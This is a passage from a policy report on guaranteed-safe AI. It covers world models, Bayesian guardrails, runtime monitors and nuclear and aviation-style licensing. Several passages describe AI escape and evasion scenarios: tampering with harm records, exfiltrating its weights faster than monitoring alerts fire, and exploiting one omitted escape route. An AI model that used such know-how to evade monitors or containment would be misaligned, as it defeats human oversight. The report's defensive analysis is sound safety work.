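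Past frequencies are a poor guide to physical attacks, because an attacker can look for a place where the model is wrong and choose when to exploit the error. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine is the one the proof describes, since it could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Customers who use an AI service over the internet could not inspect the machine at all. He concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which companies might refuse and which could create new security risks.

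Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the barriers to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. That result alone should not worry developers too much, since verifying small neural networks is also NP-complete and researchers do it regularly. The gap between the world model and the world seems a more serious obstacle, and faster computers would not close it.

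Hatfield-Dodds says of guaranteed-safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer this kind of criticism by saying that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If one of the written assumptions is that a network never duplicates messages, a regulator can examine it and send someone to check it.

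But this answer leaves out one advantage of testing. A drug trial can reveal a side effect that nobody had thought of, because the patients' bodies contain every mechanism that matters, whether or not anyone has described it. A proof covers only the mechanisms that someone has put into the model.

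## Can the world-model problem be solved or avoided?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have several ways of coping with a world model that may be wrong. Modellers can make the model deliberately pessimistic, use many models at once, have AI write better ones, or check the model against reality while the system runs. They can also limit the AI to tasks for which a small model is enough. These methods deal well with uncertain quantities, but most offer little protection against a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

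### Allowing for the worst case

Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, modellers should overstate a system's possible effects where they can, which engineers call over-approximation. In the pressure tank example, the model set the chance of an upward step at 0.4, and the certified bound was far too low if the chance was really 0.45. A more cautious modeller could allow any chance up to 0.45 and let it change from minute to minute.

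The old certificate fails under this model. The engineer has to find a new number c for which B(x) = c^(x−20) never rises on average:

0.45c + 0.55/c ≤ 1.

The largest such number is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A lower chance of an upward step only makes B fall, so checking 0.45 covers all the lower values too. The new bound is

(0.45 / 0.55)²⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 per cent. If the true chance is 0.4 after all, the tank is as safe as it ever was, but the engineer can no longer prove it. To get the bound below ARIA's sample limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineer would need a tank that bursts only at +46, where +23 was enough before. If the model allowed chances up to 0.48, the tank would have to hold until +116. At 0.5, the largest possible c is 1, so B equals 1 everywhere and the bound is 100 per cent. That certificate is valid, but it would be equally valid for any tank at all.

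In the most ambitious version that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, modellers would start from the laws of physics and replace the detailed state of the world, such as the position of every molecule, with a coarser one, such as the pressure. They would then prove that the coarse model is a "sound abstraction", meaning that it allows for everything the detailed model allows. A safety proof about the coarse model would then also hold for the detailed one. The computation would be immense, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the models in layers, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

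Proponents would model human behaviour with nondeterminism, so the proof has to hold for everything the model allows people to do. Suppose a grid controller relies on a battery to power a hospital until an operator responds to an alarm. If the model allows up to 5 minutes for the response, the battery must last 5 minutes. If it allows up to 30, the battery must be six times as large. If the operator might never respond, no battery is large enough, and the controller has to be safe without the operator's help.

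Nondeterminism also discards useful information. Two operators who each independently miss one alarm in 100 would very rarely miss the same one, but without probabilities, the proof has to allow for both of them missing every alarm. Over-approximation therefore suits systems with large, cheap safety margins much better than systems that rely mainly on people's good sense for safety. It also doesn't help with possibilities missing from the model, such as a stuck valve that raises the tank's pressure by 20 units at once.

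### Considering many theories at once

A modeller who cannot choose between several models could require a system to be safe under all the plausible ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a bound on risk. If one of the models is correct, but nobody knows which, then an action that is safe enough under the model that predicts the most harm is also safe enough under the correct one. Always relying on the model that predicts the most harm would rarely allow any action, so the method gives less weight to models that fit the evidence badly.

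The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability, and its posterior probability after the data D is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) P(D | τ).

For each proposed action, the system finds the theory τ̃ with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk of harm. The true theory τ* cannot have a higher product, so

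P(τ* | D) P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(τ̃ | D) P(harm | τ̃).

With enough independent observations, the true theory ends up with a higher posterior than any other. Dividing both sides by P(τ* | D) then gives

P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(harm | τ̃).

The system can calculate the right-hand side without knowing which theory is true. But the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and the observations an AI collects while acting are not independent, because each action affects what the AI sees next.

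Another result in the paper does not require independent data. The system ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The most pessimistic theory in the set therefore gives a valid upper limit on the risk. The proof resembles the pressure tank's certificate. If the true theory's posterior is q, then 1/q never rises on average, so the chance that 1/q ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

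However, α may have to be tiny. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and the developer wanted 99 per cent confidence, α would have to be below one in 100 million. The set could then contain tens of millions of theories, and any one of them could be enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with different average rewards, and an explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail used all 1,024 possible theories about the rewards, so the true one was always among them. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely stopped the agent, and explosions were frequent. There were few explosions with α close to 0, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent got little reward. The formal guarantee requires α to be very low, below about 0.00005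 for 95 per cent confidence with 1,024 equally likely theories. Intermediate values worked roughly as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

Both results assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, so somebody must have included it among the candidates. Suppose an engineer considers only two theories of the tank, with upward chances of 0.40 and 0.42, and the true chance is 0.45. The data will increasingly favour 0.42, because it is closer to the truth. The method will then put the risk of a burst at 0.16 per cent, when the true risk is 1.8 per cent, and more data will make the engineer more confident in the wrong figure.

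The data can also mislead if the AI interferes with how people record harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two. If the AI tampers with the records, the new data will favour the theory about recording. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the AI tampers, so if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can try to prevent the first attempt.

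### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a practical system along these lines. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that the guardrail would block actions it judged too risky and that LawZero planned to begin with open-source models.

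A guardrail that is itself an AI might have hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely. They would label most human writing as "someone claimed X" and keep it separate from the statement "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers. Their main theorem has the form

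P( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) groups possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. It defines R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C as the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards doing so. These are arguments about training rather than measurements of a trained system, so the paper calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

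Even if the assumptions are correct, the theorem does not solve the adequacy problem. Its guarantee is relative to the best conclusions anyone could draw from the training data, and Bengio and colleagues state that it does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If nothing in the data suggested that a particular cable overheats, an honest predictor would still approve a plan to overload it.

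In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he believed the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. According to the programme's introduction, critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing so fast. A halt to scaling would largely remove the worry about timing.

### World models written by AI

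Language models can already propose theories that a modeller left out, which is what the Bayesian bound most needs. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 suggested formulas for an unknown system. An ordinary numerical program fitted each formula to the data, weighted it by how well it explained the data, and chose the next experiment to tell the leading formulas apart. The program also reported the errors to Claude, which suggested new formulas. In one run, the correct formula was missing from the list at first but was on it by the ninth observation.

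On four sets of simulated scientific problems, the method's final predictions had a lower error than the language model's direct predictions and those of the other AI systems compared. In another test, the list of 12 formulas always contained the correct one, and after 20 observations the numerical program picked it 85 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Claude. This is impressive for so little data, but the program still picked a wrong formula in about one case in seven. Its estimates of uncertainty cover only the formulas on its current list.

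A model that predicts well may still be wrong about how the system works. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) used a similar method to find laws for the speed of simulated chemical reactions. For one reaction, the agent's law passed the accuracy test with an error of 0.033, against a limit of 0.05. But it included extra factors for the acidity and two substances that had no effect on the reaction.

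For another reaction, the true speed kept rising as the concentration of an ingredient increased, while the agent's law predicted that it would level off. That law failed the accuracy test, but it illustrates a risk for safety proofs. A verifier using such a law could prove that the reaction never exceeds a certain speed, however much of the ingredient someone adds, even though the real reaction has no such maximum.

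Murphy scored the agent on its predictions for new experiments, not on whether it had found the true mechanism, partly because different mechanisms can give similar predictions. Sometimes more data of the same kind will never separate them. For example, the speed at which a simple circuit charges depends on the product of its resistance and its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), so measuring that speed does not determine either one separately. A circuit with twice the resistance and half the capacitance charges equally fast but draws half the current. Anyone who wanted to prove that the wires will not overheat would need to know the current, so they would have to measure something besides the charging speed.

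*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) presents a program that detects such cases. It calculates how each prediction changes when the model's parameters change slightly. If some combined change in the parameters leaves every prediction the same, the data cannot determine those parameters. The program then checks whether this is true of every experiment of the same kind and, if so, certifies that only a different kind of experiment can help. For a model of how the body absorbs a drug, it recommended adding an intravenous dose, which pharmacologists already do.

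They also applied the program to an existing test in which AI agents investigate simulated physical worlds. In two of the worlds, the top mark for explanation depended on a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation test. In worlds without this problem, five of nine failed.

A regulator could use this program to decide which further measurements to demand. But the program examines the parameters of a model someone has already proposed, so it cannot detect a mechanism the model lacks.

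Rare events cause more trouble, because average accuracy mostly reflects common ones. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments without running them. When trained only on successful runs, the model was least accurate on programs with bugs, where predictions were most useful, so its developers added failed runs to the training data. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) instructs a language model to cover every plausible case, including ones absent from its data, and warns that missing a rare case is usually worse than a small error in a common one. These precautions are sensible, but developers cannot collect training data from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

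Most of these experiments use simulations, where researchers know the right answer. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) also tests its method on real scientific systems and reports that the resulting models had understandable mechanisms and fitted the data better. High accuracy on new cases would be good evidence that a model is adequate if the tests covered every condition the AI might bring about. Testing all of them is realistic for a chemical reaction with seven adjustable inputs, but not for a national power grid.

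### Checking the model while the system runs

A developer can also accept that the model may be wrong and watch for the moment when reality departs from it. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the necessary checks from the safety proof. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) starts with a proof of the form

A → [α*] S.

Here α is one cycle of operation, in which the controller decides and the physical world responds. The formula means that if condition A holds at the start, the safety property S holds after any number of cycles. After each real cycle, the monitor checks whether α could have taken the system from its old state x to its new state x⁺. ModelPlex converts this check into simple arithmetic and proves that the conversion is correct. As long as every cycle passes the check, the system has done only what the model allows,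 so the proof applies to it.

Suppose a controller adds f litres of water a minute to a 100-litre reservoir, and the model allows for some of the water leaking from the pipe on the way. The monitor would check that

x + f ≤ 100  and  x ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + f.

The left-hand condition tests the controller's decision before any water flows, so even an unverified neural network could safely choose f if the model is right. The right-hand condition tests the model. If the reservoir held 60 litres, the controller added 10 and the gauge then showed 75, the extra 5 litres must have come from a source the modeller left out. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents such monitors as a way to transfer a safety proof from the model to the real machine.

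Unlike the other methods, a monitor can reveal a missing mechanism that nobody has guessed. But it helps only if

time to detect the error + time to reach safety < time until the harm.

Suppose the pressure tank's cooling pump fails and the pressure begins to rise with probability 0.9 each minute. The monitor might check every 15 minutes and raise an alarm if the pressure rose in at least 13 of them. With a working pump, this would cause a false alarm about once every five weeks. If the pump failed at the start of a 15-minute period, the monitor would usually raise an alarm at the end of it, when the pressure would be around +12. The tank would burst about ten minutes later, which is enough time to open a relief valve but not to cool the tank for half an hour. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but cause more false alarms.

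With digital systems, there may be even less time. An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could copy itself through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI allows its monitoring system to raise an alert. Some harms, such as publishing instructions for a dangerous virus, take only one step, so the first observation that contradicts the world model may be the harm itself.

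The backup controller in ARIA's gatekeeper plan has a related weakness, because the proof that it can restore safety also relies on the world model. If an alarm shows that the model is wrong, the backup may no longer be reliable. Developers can reduce this risk by making the backup depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a relief valve that is pushed open by the fluid's pressure would still work if the model of the pump were wrong.

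### Making the world smaller

A certificate can hold under much more uncertainty if it covers only a short period. If the pressure tank's chance of an upward step may be anything up to 0.5, there is no useful bound on the chance of a burst over unlimited operation. But if the pressure starts at 0, the chance of a burst within an hour is at most about 1 per cent. Within 19 minutes it is zero, whatever the probabilities, because the pressure rises by at most one unit a minute and the tank bursts at +20.

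However, small risks add up when people keep renewing the certificate. If the operators reset the pressure to 0 every hour and the tank had a 1 per cent risk of bursting each hour, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of bursting within 100 hours. The effects of an AI system may also outlast its certificate. Shutting the system down after a week would not remove a flaw from the software it wrote or make people forget its advice.

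Developers can also put the AI in a setting that is easier to model. Proving that a robot arm behind a locked fence is safe requires a good model of the arm and the fence, but hardly any model of people. This works well for factories, but companies want general-purpose AI largely because it can deal with open-ended situations, so restrictions strict enough to make the proof easy would remove much of its value.

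Some specifications need no world model because they concern only what the AI does, not what happens as a result. A bank could program its software to refuse any payment above £1,000 that a manager has not approved, without predicting anything about the economy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested such rules on AI agents in three benchmarks. The agents broke the rules in 20 to 78 per cent of runs without enforcement, depending on the model and the task. When software enforced the rules, it blocked every violation, and the agents completed their tasks at least as well.

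These results are a strong reason to use such rules wherever they apply, since no mistake about the world can invalidate them. But an agent could obey every payment rule and still make a terrible investment, and a developer would again need a world model to rule that out.

### The proponents' general replies

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

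This is a good answer to someone who would rely on tests or another method of running a powerful AI safely, but not to someone who would rather wait, because waiting requires much weaker assumptions. A laboratory that locks up a dangerous virus has to trust the lock, but it doesn't have to predict how an epidemic would spread. Similarly, a government can keep a halt in place without modelling everything that a more capable AI might do.

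Their other reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This suggests that chaos and complexity are not absolute barriers, but it doesn't cover accidents. An AI can cause harm without understanding the world well, as when the grid controller overloads a cable.

Carrying out a plan is also easier than proving that no harmful plan exists. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 possible escape routes, and its modellers have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of describing each one correctly. They would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right, while an AI trying to escape would need to find just one mistake. The AI could also change its plan when it met an obstacle, as a driver turns off when a road is blocked, whereas a certificate has to allow for every obstacle in advance.

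The argument is weakest when the AI has a better model of the world than the auditors. An accurate model then exists, but it is in the AI's parameters, where people cannot read it. If the AI writes the model down, the auditors can check each line, but they may not notice what is missing.

An honest predictor such as Scientist AI would be most useful here, since it would have no motive for leaving anything out. Bengio and colleagues would train it to explain its answers in plain statements, penalising explanations that did not support the conclusions. They acknowledge that it might still hold beliefs it could not put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows). In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and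 that this is enough for safety.

That may be true of a guardrail that answers one question at a time. If the predictor's answer seems uncertain about whether an action is harmful, the guardrail can block the action. But an omission from a written world model gives no such warning. If the predictor had information about an escape route that it could not describe, the auditors could certify the data centre without learning that the route existed.

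## Which demonstrated milestones could license which activities?

A regulator could permit some activities without settling every doubt about world models. An AI that schedules deliveries needs a much smaller world model than a training run does, and a mistake in that model would do much less damage. The regulator could therefore issue licences in steps, each requiring its own evidence. Aviation and nuclear regulators already license dangerous machines using numerical limits on risk, though neither relies on the numbers alone.

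### How aviation regulators use a number

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people.

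British officials derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10 per cent of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to add up the total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

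10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The calculation starts from an accident record, which frontier AI does not have, and ends with a guess about how many ways an airliner can fail. The guess has done little harm. Airliners have since flown for decades with acceptable results, and the FAA gives that record as its reason for keeping the figure.

To get approval, a manufacturer needs more than a calculation showing that a failure is improbable enough. The FAA considers the calculation insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data and, where necessary, confirm the effects of a failure in flight, on the ground or in a simulator. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems.

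An AI regulator could adapt this rule by requiring that no single false assumption in a world model could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a certificate relies on 20 assumptions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being false. There is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one is false, but only a 1.7 per cent chance that two or more are. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire or a maintenance error, that could defeat supposedly independent parts together. In a data centre, the AI itself might be the common cause if it searched for a way past both barriers.

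The guidance also emphasises documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. Congress asked for this in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a certain fault faster than the crews did, which in guaranteed-safe AI would be an error in how the world model represents human behaviour.

### How nuclear regulators came to use one

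American officials began licensing reactors long before they could calculate the risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, quotes a 1956 letter to Congress that said public safety depended partly on "recognizing all possible accidents" that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material. That requirement is very close to the problem of world-model adequacy.

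Nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary reactors until 1975. Before then, engineers made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and added several layers of protection. Officials did not directly address how safe was safe enough or calculate the remaining risk.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 prompted the NRC to adopt numerical safety goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from other accidents or to their risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Because these goals are awkward to apply to individual plants, the NRC's staff use two simpler guidelines. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. If a plant exceeds either figure, the staff expect its owner to propose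 only changes that do not increase that risk.

These guidelines allow some risk of accidents. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years at exactly the permitted risk of core damage, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about one in three.

In 1980, the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. So they proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release. Asking for this second barrier was a sensible response to an analysis too uncertain to support a smaller number.

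The NRC has never meant the goals to be the sole basis for a licence. Its advisers warned in 1987 that risk analysis is inevitably incomplete, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the industry, shows how unstable the results can be. Watts Bar and Sequoyah are nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and operator. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident. After recalculation, the figure fell to twice as likely.

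The newest American rule for licensing reactors still lets applicants combine different kinds of evidence. The NRC (2026) issued Part 53 in March 2026 to make approval of new reactors faster and cheaper. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), it is optional and less prescriptive than the existing processes. Under eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*, an applicant must show that safety features work by analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or some combination of these.

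### Failures that people could survive

Aviation and nuclear power both improved by investigating accidents. Even a terrible air crash leaves other aircraft, engineers and a regulator who can ground the fleet. The accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, but the NRC could still change its rules afterward. Regulators could begin with rough estimates because they expected to still be there after an accident to correct them.

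The same approach could work for an AI that controls a water network, since its worst failures would probably be local. It suits frontier training much less well, because if a model escaped human control permanently, nobody could use the accident to set a better limit for the next one. Nuclear engineers could also calculate an upper bound on the public consequences of the accidents they considered, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI more capable than any that exists.

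### A ladder of milestones

No regulator has adopted a set of milestones for guaranteed-safe AI. The milestones below are this report's own synthesis of the evidence, not a published standard. They are ordered roughly by how much of the world the proofs have to describe, starting with the least.

| Milestone | What it could license | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A verified software and hardware stack for a data centre that survives attack | Running existing models, with tools, inside that data centre | Engineers have verified kernels and cryptographic libraries, but apparently no complete data centre |
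| A certified learned controller in real operation | That controller at that site, for a renewable period | Certificates exist for small simulated systems, and ARIA cancelled its larger demonstrations |
| A world model whose registered predictions hold on cases chosen by opponents | Use of the model in certificates, within the conditions tested | Apparently untried for any model behind an AI safety certificate |
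| A harm specification that survives audit | Use of the specification in one domain | Definitions of harm exist, but even specifications of short programs often contain errors |
| A gate on the outputs of a general-purpose agent | Listed kinds of action by agents behind the gate | Software can enforce simple rules, but nobody can verify open-ended advice |
| A bound on the risk from a whole training run | One stage of that run at a time | No developer has published one |

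For the data centre, the developer would supply machine-checked proofs that the operating systems and network equipment keep the AI's programs isolated, along with evidence that the chips match their description in the proofs. An outside red team would get the full source code, control of one machine inside the data centre and the strongest AI models available. The developer would fail if the red team sent a single unapproved message out of the building.

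ARIA's planned contest between Blue and Red Teams resembles this test on a smaller scale. Ammann also wants verified software to survive changes and integration with other systems, which matters because data-centre software changes constantly. Aviation has a workable rule for handling changes. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it assesses the change, and the result may range from a statement that the old analysis still applies to a plan for entirely new evidence.

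A certified controller would have to run a real system, such as a water network, with a runtime monitor and a backup. Inspectors could begin in shadow mode, in which the controller issues instructions that nobody carries out. This would test the world model's everyday predictions but not reveal errors that appear only when the controller's own actions change the network. The inspectors would therefore also need a period of real operation, in which they introduced small faults, such as a false sensor reading, and checked whether the backup took over in time.

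Even a full year of operation would provide little evidence about rare failures. If each hour were an independent trial, a year without a violation would show only that violations probably happen less than once in 2,900 hours. The certificate would have to support any stronger claim, so the inspectors would also need good evidence that its world model is accurate.

The modellers would provide that evidence by registering their predictions before anyone ran the experiments, and a team trying to prove them wrong would choose the conditions. A certificate's world model is supposed to cover everything that could happen, so one confirmed result outside the predicted range would be enough to fail the model. The modellers could protect themselves by predicting very wide ranges, so they should also have to show that the same model supports a useful certificate.

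The regulator would need to know how good the opponents were at finding omissions. It could give them copies of the model, each with one important mechanism removed, and count how many of the omissions they found. If they found 40 out of 50, their estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent. This would probably overstate their ability, because the test can only remove mechanisms that someone already knows about, and the most worrying omissions are the ones nobody has thought of.

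Auditors of a harm specification would look for cases where the formal definition differs from people's judgement. They could show simulated events to a panel of people the system would affect. They could also offer a reward to anyone who designed a controller that met the specification but did something most of the panel condemned.

The specification should go through a trial period before any licence relies on it. The NRC did this with its safety goals, adopting a version in 1983, keeping it out of licensing for two years, and comparing it with a few decisions it had already made. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, though this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. An AI regulator could apply a draft specification to past blackouts and near misses to check whether it correctly identifies the unacceptable ones.

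A gate on a general-purpose agent would have to work even if the agent were malicious. Testers should therefore replace the agent with one of their own and try to get the gate to approve harmful actions, including harmful sequences in which each action looks harmless. They should also measure how much useful work the gate blocks, because a gate could pass the first test by approving nothing.

If the gate passed, the licence might also cover more capable agents, because a proof about a power-station schedule doesn't depend on which agent wrote the schedule. For output that people read, the regulator would have to repeat the test with each stronger agent, because that agent might be better at persuading readers to do something harmful.

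A bound for a training run would combine a verified data centre with a model of its staff and a limit on how quickly the AI's abilities could grow. Before each stage, the developer would register a forecast of those abilities, and outside evaluators would measure them when the stage ended. If the abilities exceeded the forecast, training would stop, because the containment proof might no longer cover what the model could do. Testers could also take a model trained to escape and run it inside the facility. But they could only use an existing model, so the facility would always be untested against the stronger model that the next stage would produce.

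At every step, the tests also have to convince people outside the company. Ammann observes that a proof's value depends entirely on which parties are willing to act on it. A government that had agreed to a halt would be unlikely to accept a rival's certificate if the rival had chosen the red team.

### When would a milestone change the decision?

A milestone matters to a licensing decision only if the result could move the estimated risk across the threshold for granting the licence. Let r be the extra probability of harm from granting the licence rather than refusing it, and t the highest value of r the regulator would accept. If r would be above t whether or not the developer passed a test, the test cannot affect the decision.

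Suppose a developer wants to run one stage of training, and the regulator would accept a 1 per cent risk of escape. The developer has proved that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 if the world model is adequate. Outside experts see a 10 per cent chance that the model omits an escape route, and they think the AI would find and use such a route half the time. The estimated risk is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1 per cent.

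A better verifier now lowers the proven limit to one in a billion, but the estimate falls only to 5.0 per cent, so the regulator still refuses. The NRC's advisers supported a principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10 per cent of a risk limit, which would have exposed the problem earlier. Here, one doubt accounts for five times the entire risk limit. A better verifier would help only if there were no useful proof yet, or if the other doubts were already very small, as they may be for a cryptographic library.

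A better-tested world model can change whether a regulator approves a grid controller. Suppose the regulator would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of a major blackout in the first year, and the risk proven using the model is negligible. Engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model omits something important, and a 10 per cent chance that such an omission would cause a major blackout that year. The estimated risk is 0.2 per cent, so the regulator refuses. If further testing reduced the chance of an omission to 1 per cent, the estimated risk would fall to 0.1 per cent and the regulator could approve the controller.

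The modellers then face opponents who would expose a serious omission 80 per cent of the time, and every prediction holds. If a sound model always passes, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability of an omission as

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4 per cent.

The risk of a blackout falls to about 0.04 per cent, and the regulator can grant the licence. This result depends on what share of omissions the opponents would expose. If they would expose only 40 per cent, the risk would be 0.12 per cent and the regulator would still refuse. For the licence to be granted, they must be able to find slightly more than half. Money spent on measuring the opponents' skill might therefore affect the decision more than money spent on the proof.

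### Wrongly granting and wrongly refusing

The threshold t depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If refusing a safe activity would lose a benefit B, and allowing a harmful one would cause a loss L, granting the licence is better on average when

rL < (1 − r)B,  or equivalently  r < B / (B + L).

The 0.1 per cent threshold for the grid would suit a controller that saves £10 million a year, if a major blackout would cost £10 billion.

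For frontier training, the numbers are much more speculative. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths that AI-designed medicines would have prevented, while a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The threshold would then be about 1 in 8,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would set it lower, since extinction would prevent them from living.

A regulator has a strong reason to lean towards refusing, because it can reverse a refusal the following year but cannot reverse an extinction. But a refusal that delays a verified defence could leave hospitals exposed if attackers already have capable models, and r might then be negative. A regulator may also be too cautious because the public would blame it for an accident it allowed but might never notice the patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Developers have the opposite incentive, so neither should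 choose the threshold alone.

Because nobody knows r precisely, a single threshold may suggest more accuracy than the evidence supports. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed two numbers for each risk, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. They also proposed requiring further improvements as long as these were worth the cost. An AI regulator could refuse licences above the upper number, grant them below the lower one, and ask for more safeguards in between.

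### Would an impossible condition be a permanent ban?

If no developer could ever bound the risk of a training run, making such a bound the only condition for resuming would permanently ban frontier training. That would happen if Young is right that the barriers to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Dickson's doubts are about the near term and Dalrymple's are about a world without a halt, so under either view the ban could be long but eventually end.

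PauseAI accepts that a ban might be permanent. This position is consistent, and a condition can be reasonable even if nobody can meet it. If an engineer could not make a bridge safe, few people would conclude that the safety standard had to change.

However, a permanent refusal does more harm than a temporary one. In the medicines example, a delay of a century would cause 100 million deaths instead of one million, and the threshold would rise from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 80. If better evidence might arrive within a few years, waiting for it does relatively little harm. But if it will never arrive, the regulator has to choose between a permanent ban and accepting more risk than it would have accepted to avoid a short delay.

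American courts faced a similar dispute about nuclear power. Labour unions challenged a company's permit to build a reactor because officials had not yet made a final finding that it would be safe. The law article *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* recounts that the Supreme Court sided with the officials, noting that Congress wanted to give them wide latitude with a new technology. The company built the reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. Some of its fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was injured.

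This precedent supports licensing in stages, but it fits the construction of a data centre better than a training run. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so officials could safely postpone the final decision until the building was finished. A partly trained model, however, may already be able to cause harm. The reactor's owners would also have lost their investment if officials had refused an operating licence, and this kind of pressure is why Aguirre wants guarantees before development.

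Others would still require strong evidence but would not insist that all of it be proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept safety cases that combine theory with experiments, and OpenAI treats a full safety case as an ideal to work towards.

Aviation regulators also make exceptions where a numerical standard is unworkable. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its usual probability rules and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. So many different events can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for calculating how likely the equipment is to fail when needed. An AI regulator could treat human behaviour in a data centre the same way. It could require that no one person be able to connect the building to the internet, and test whether that was true, rather than ask for the probability that an operator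 would help the AI escape.

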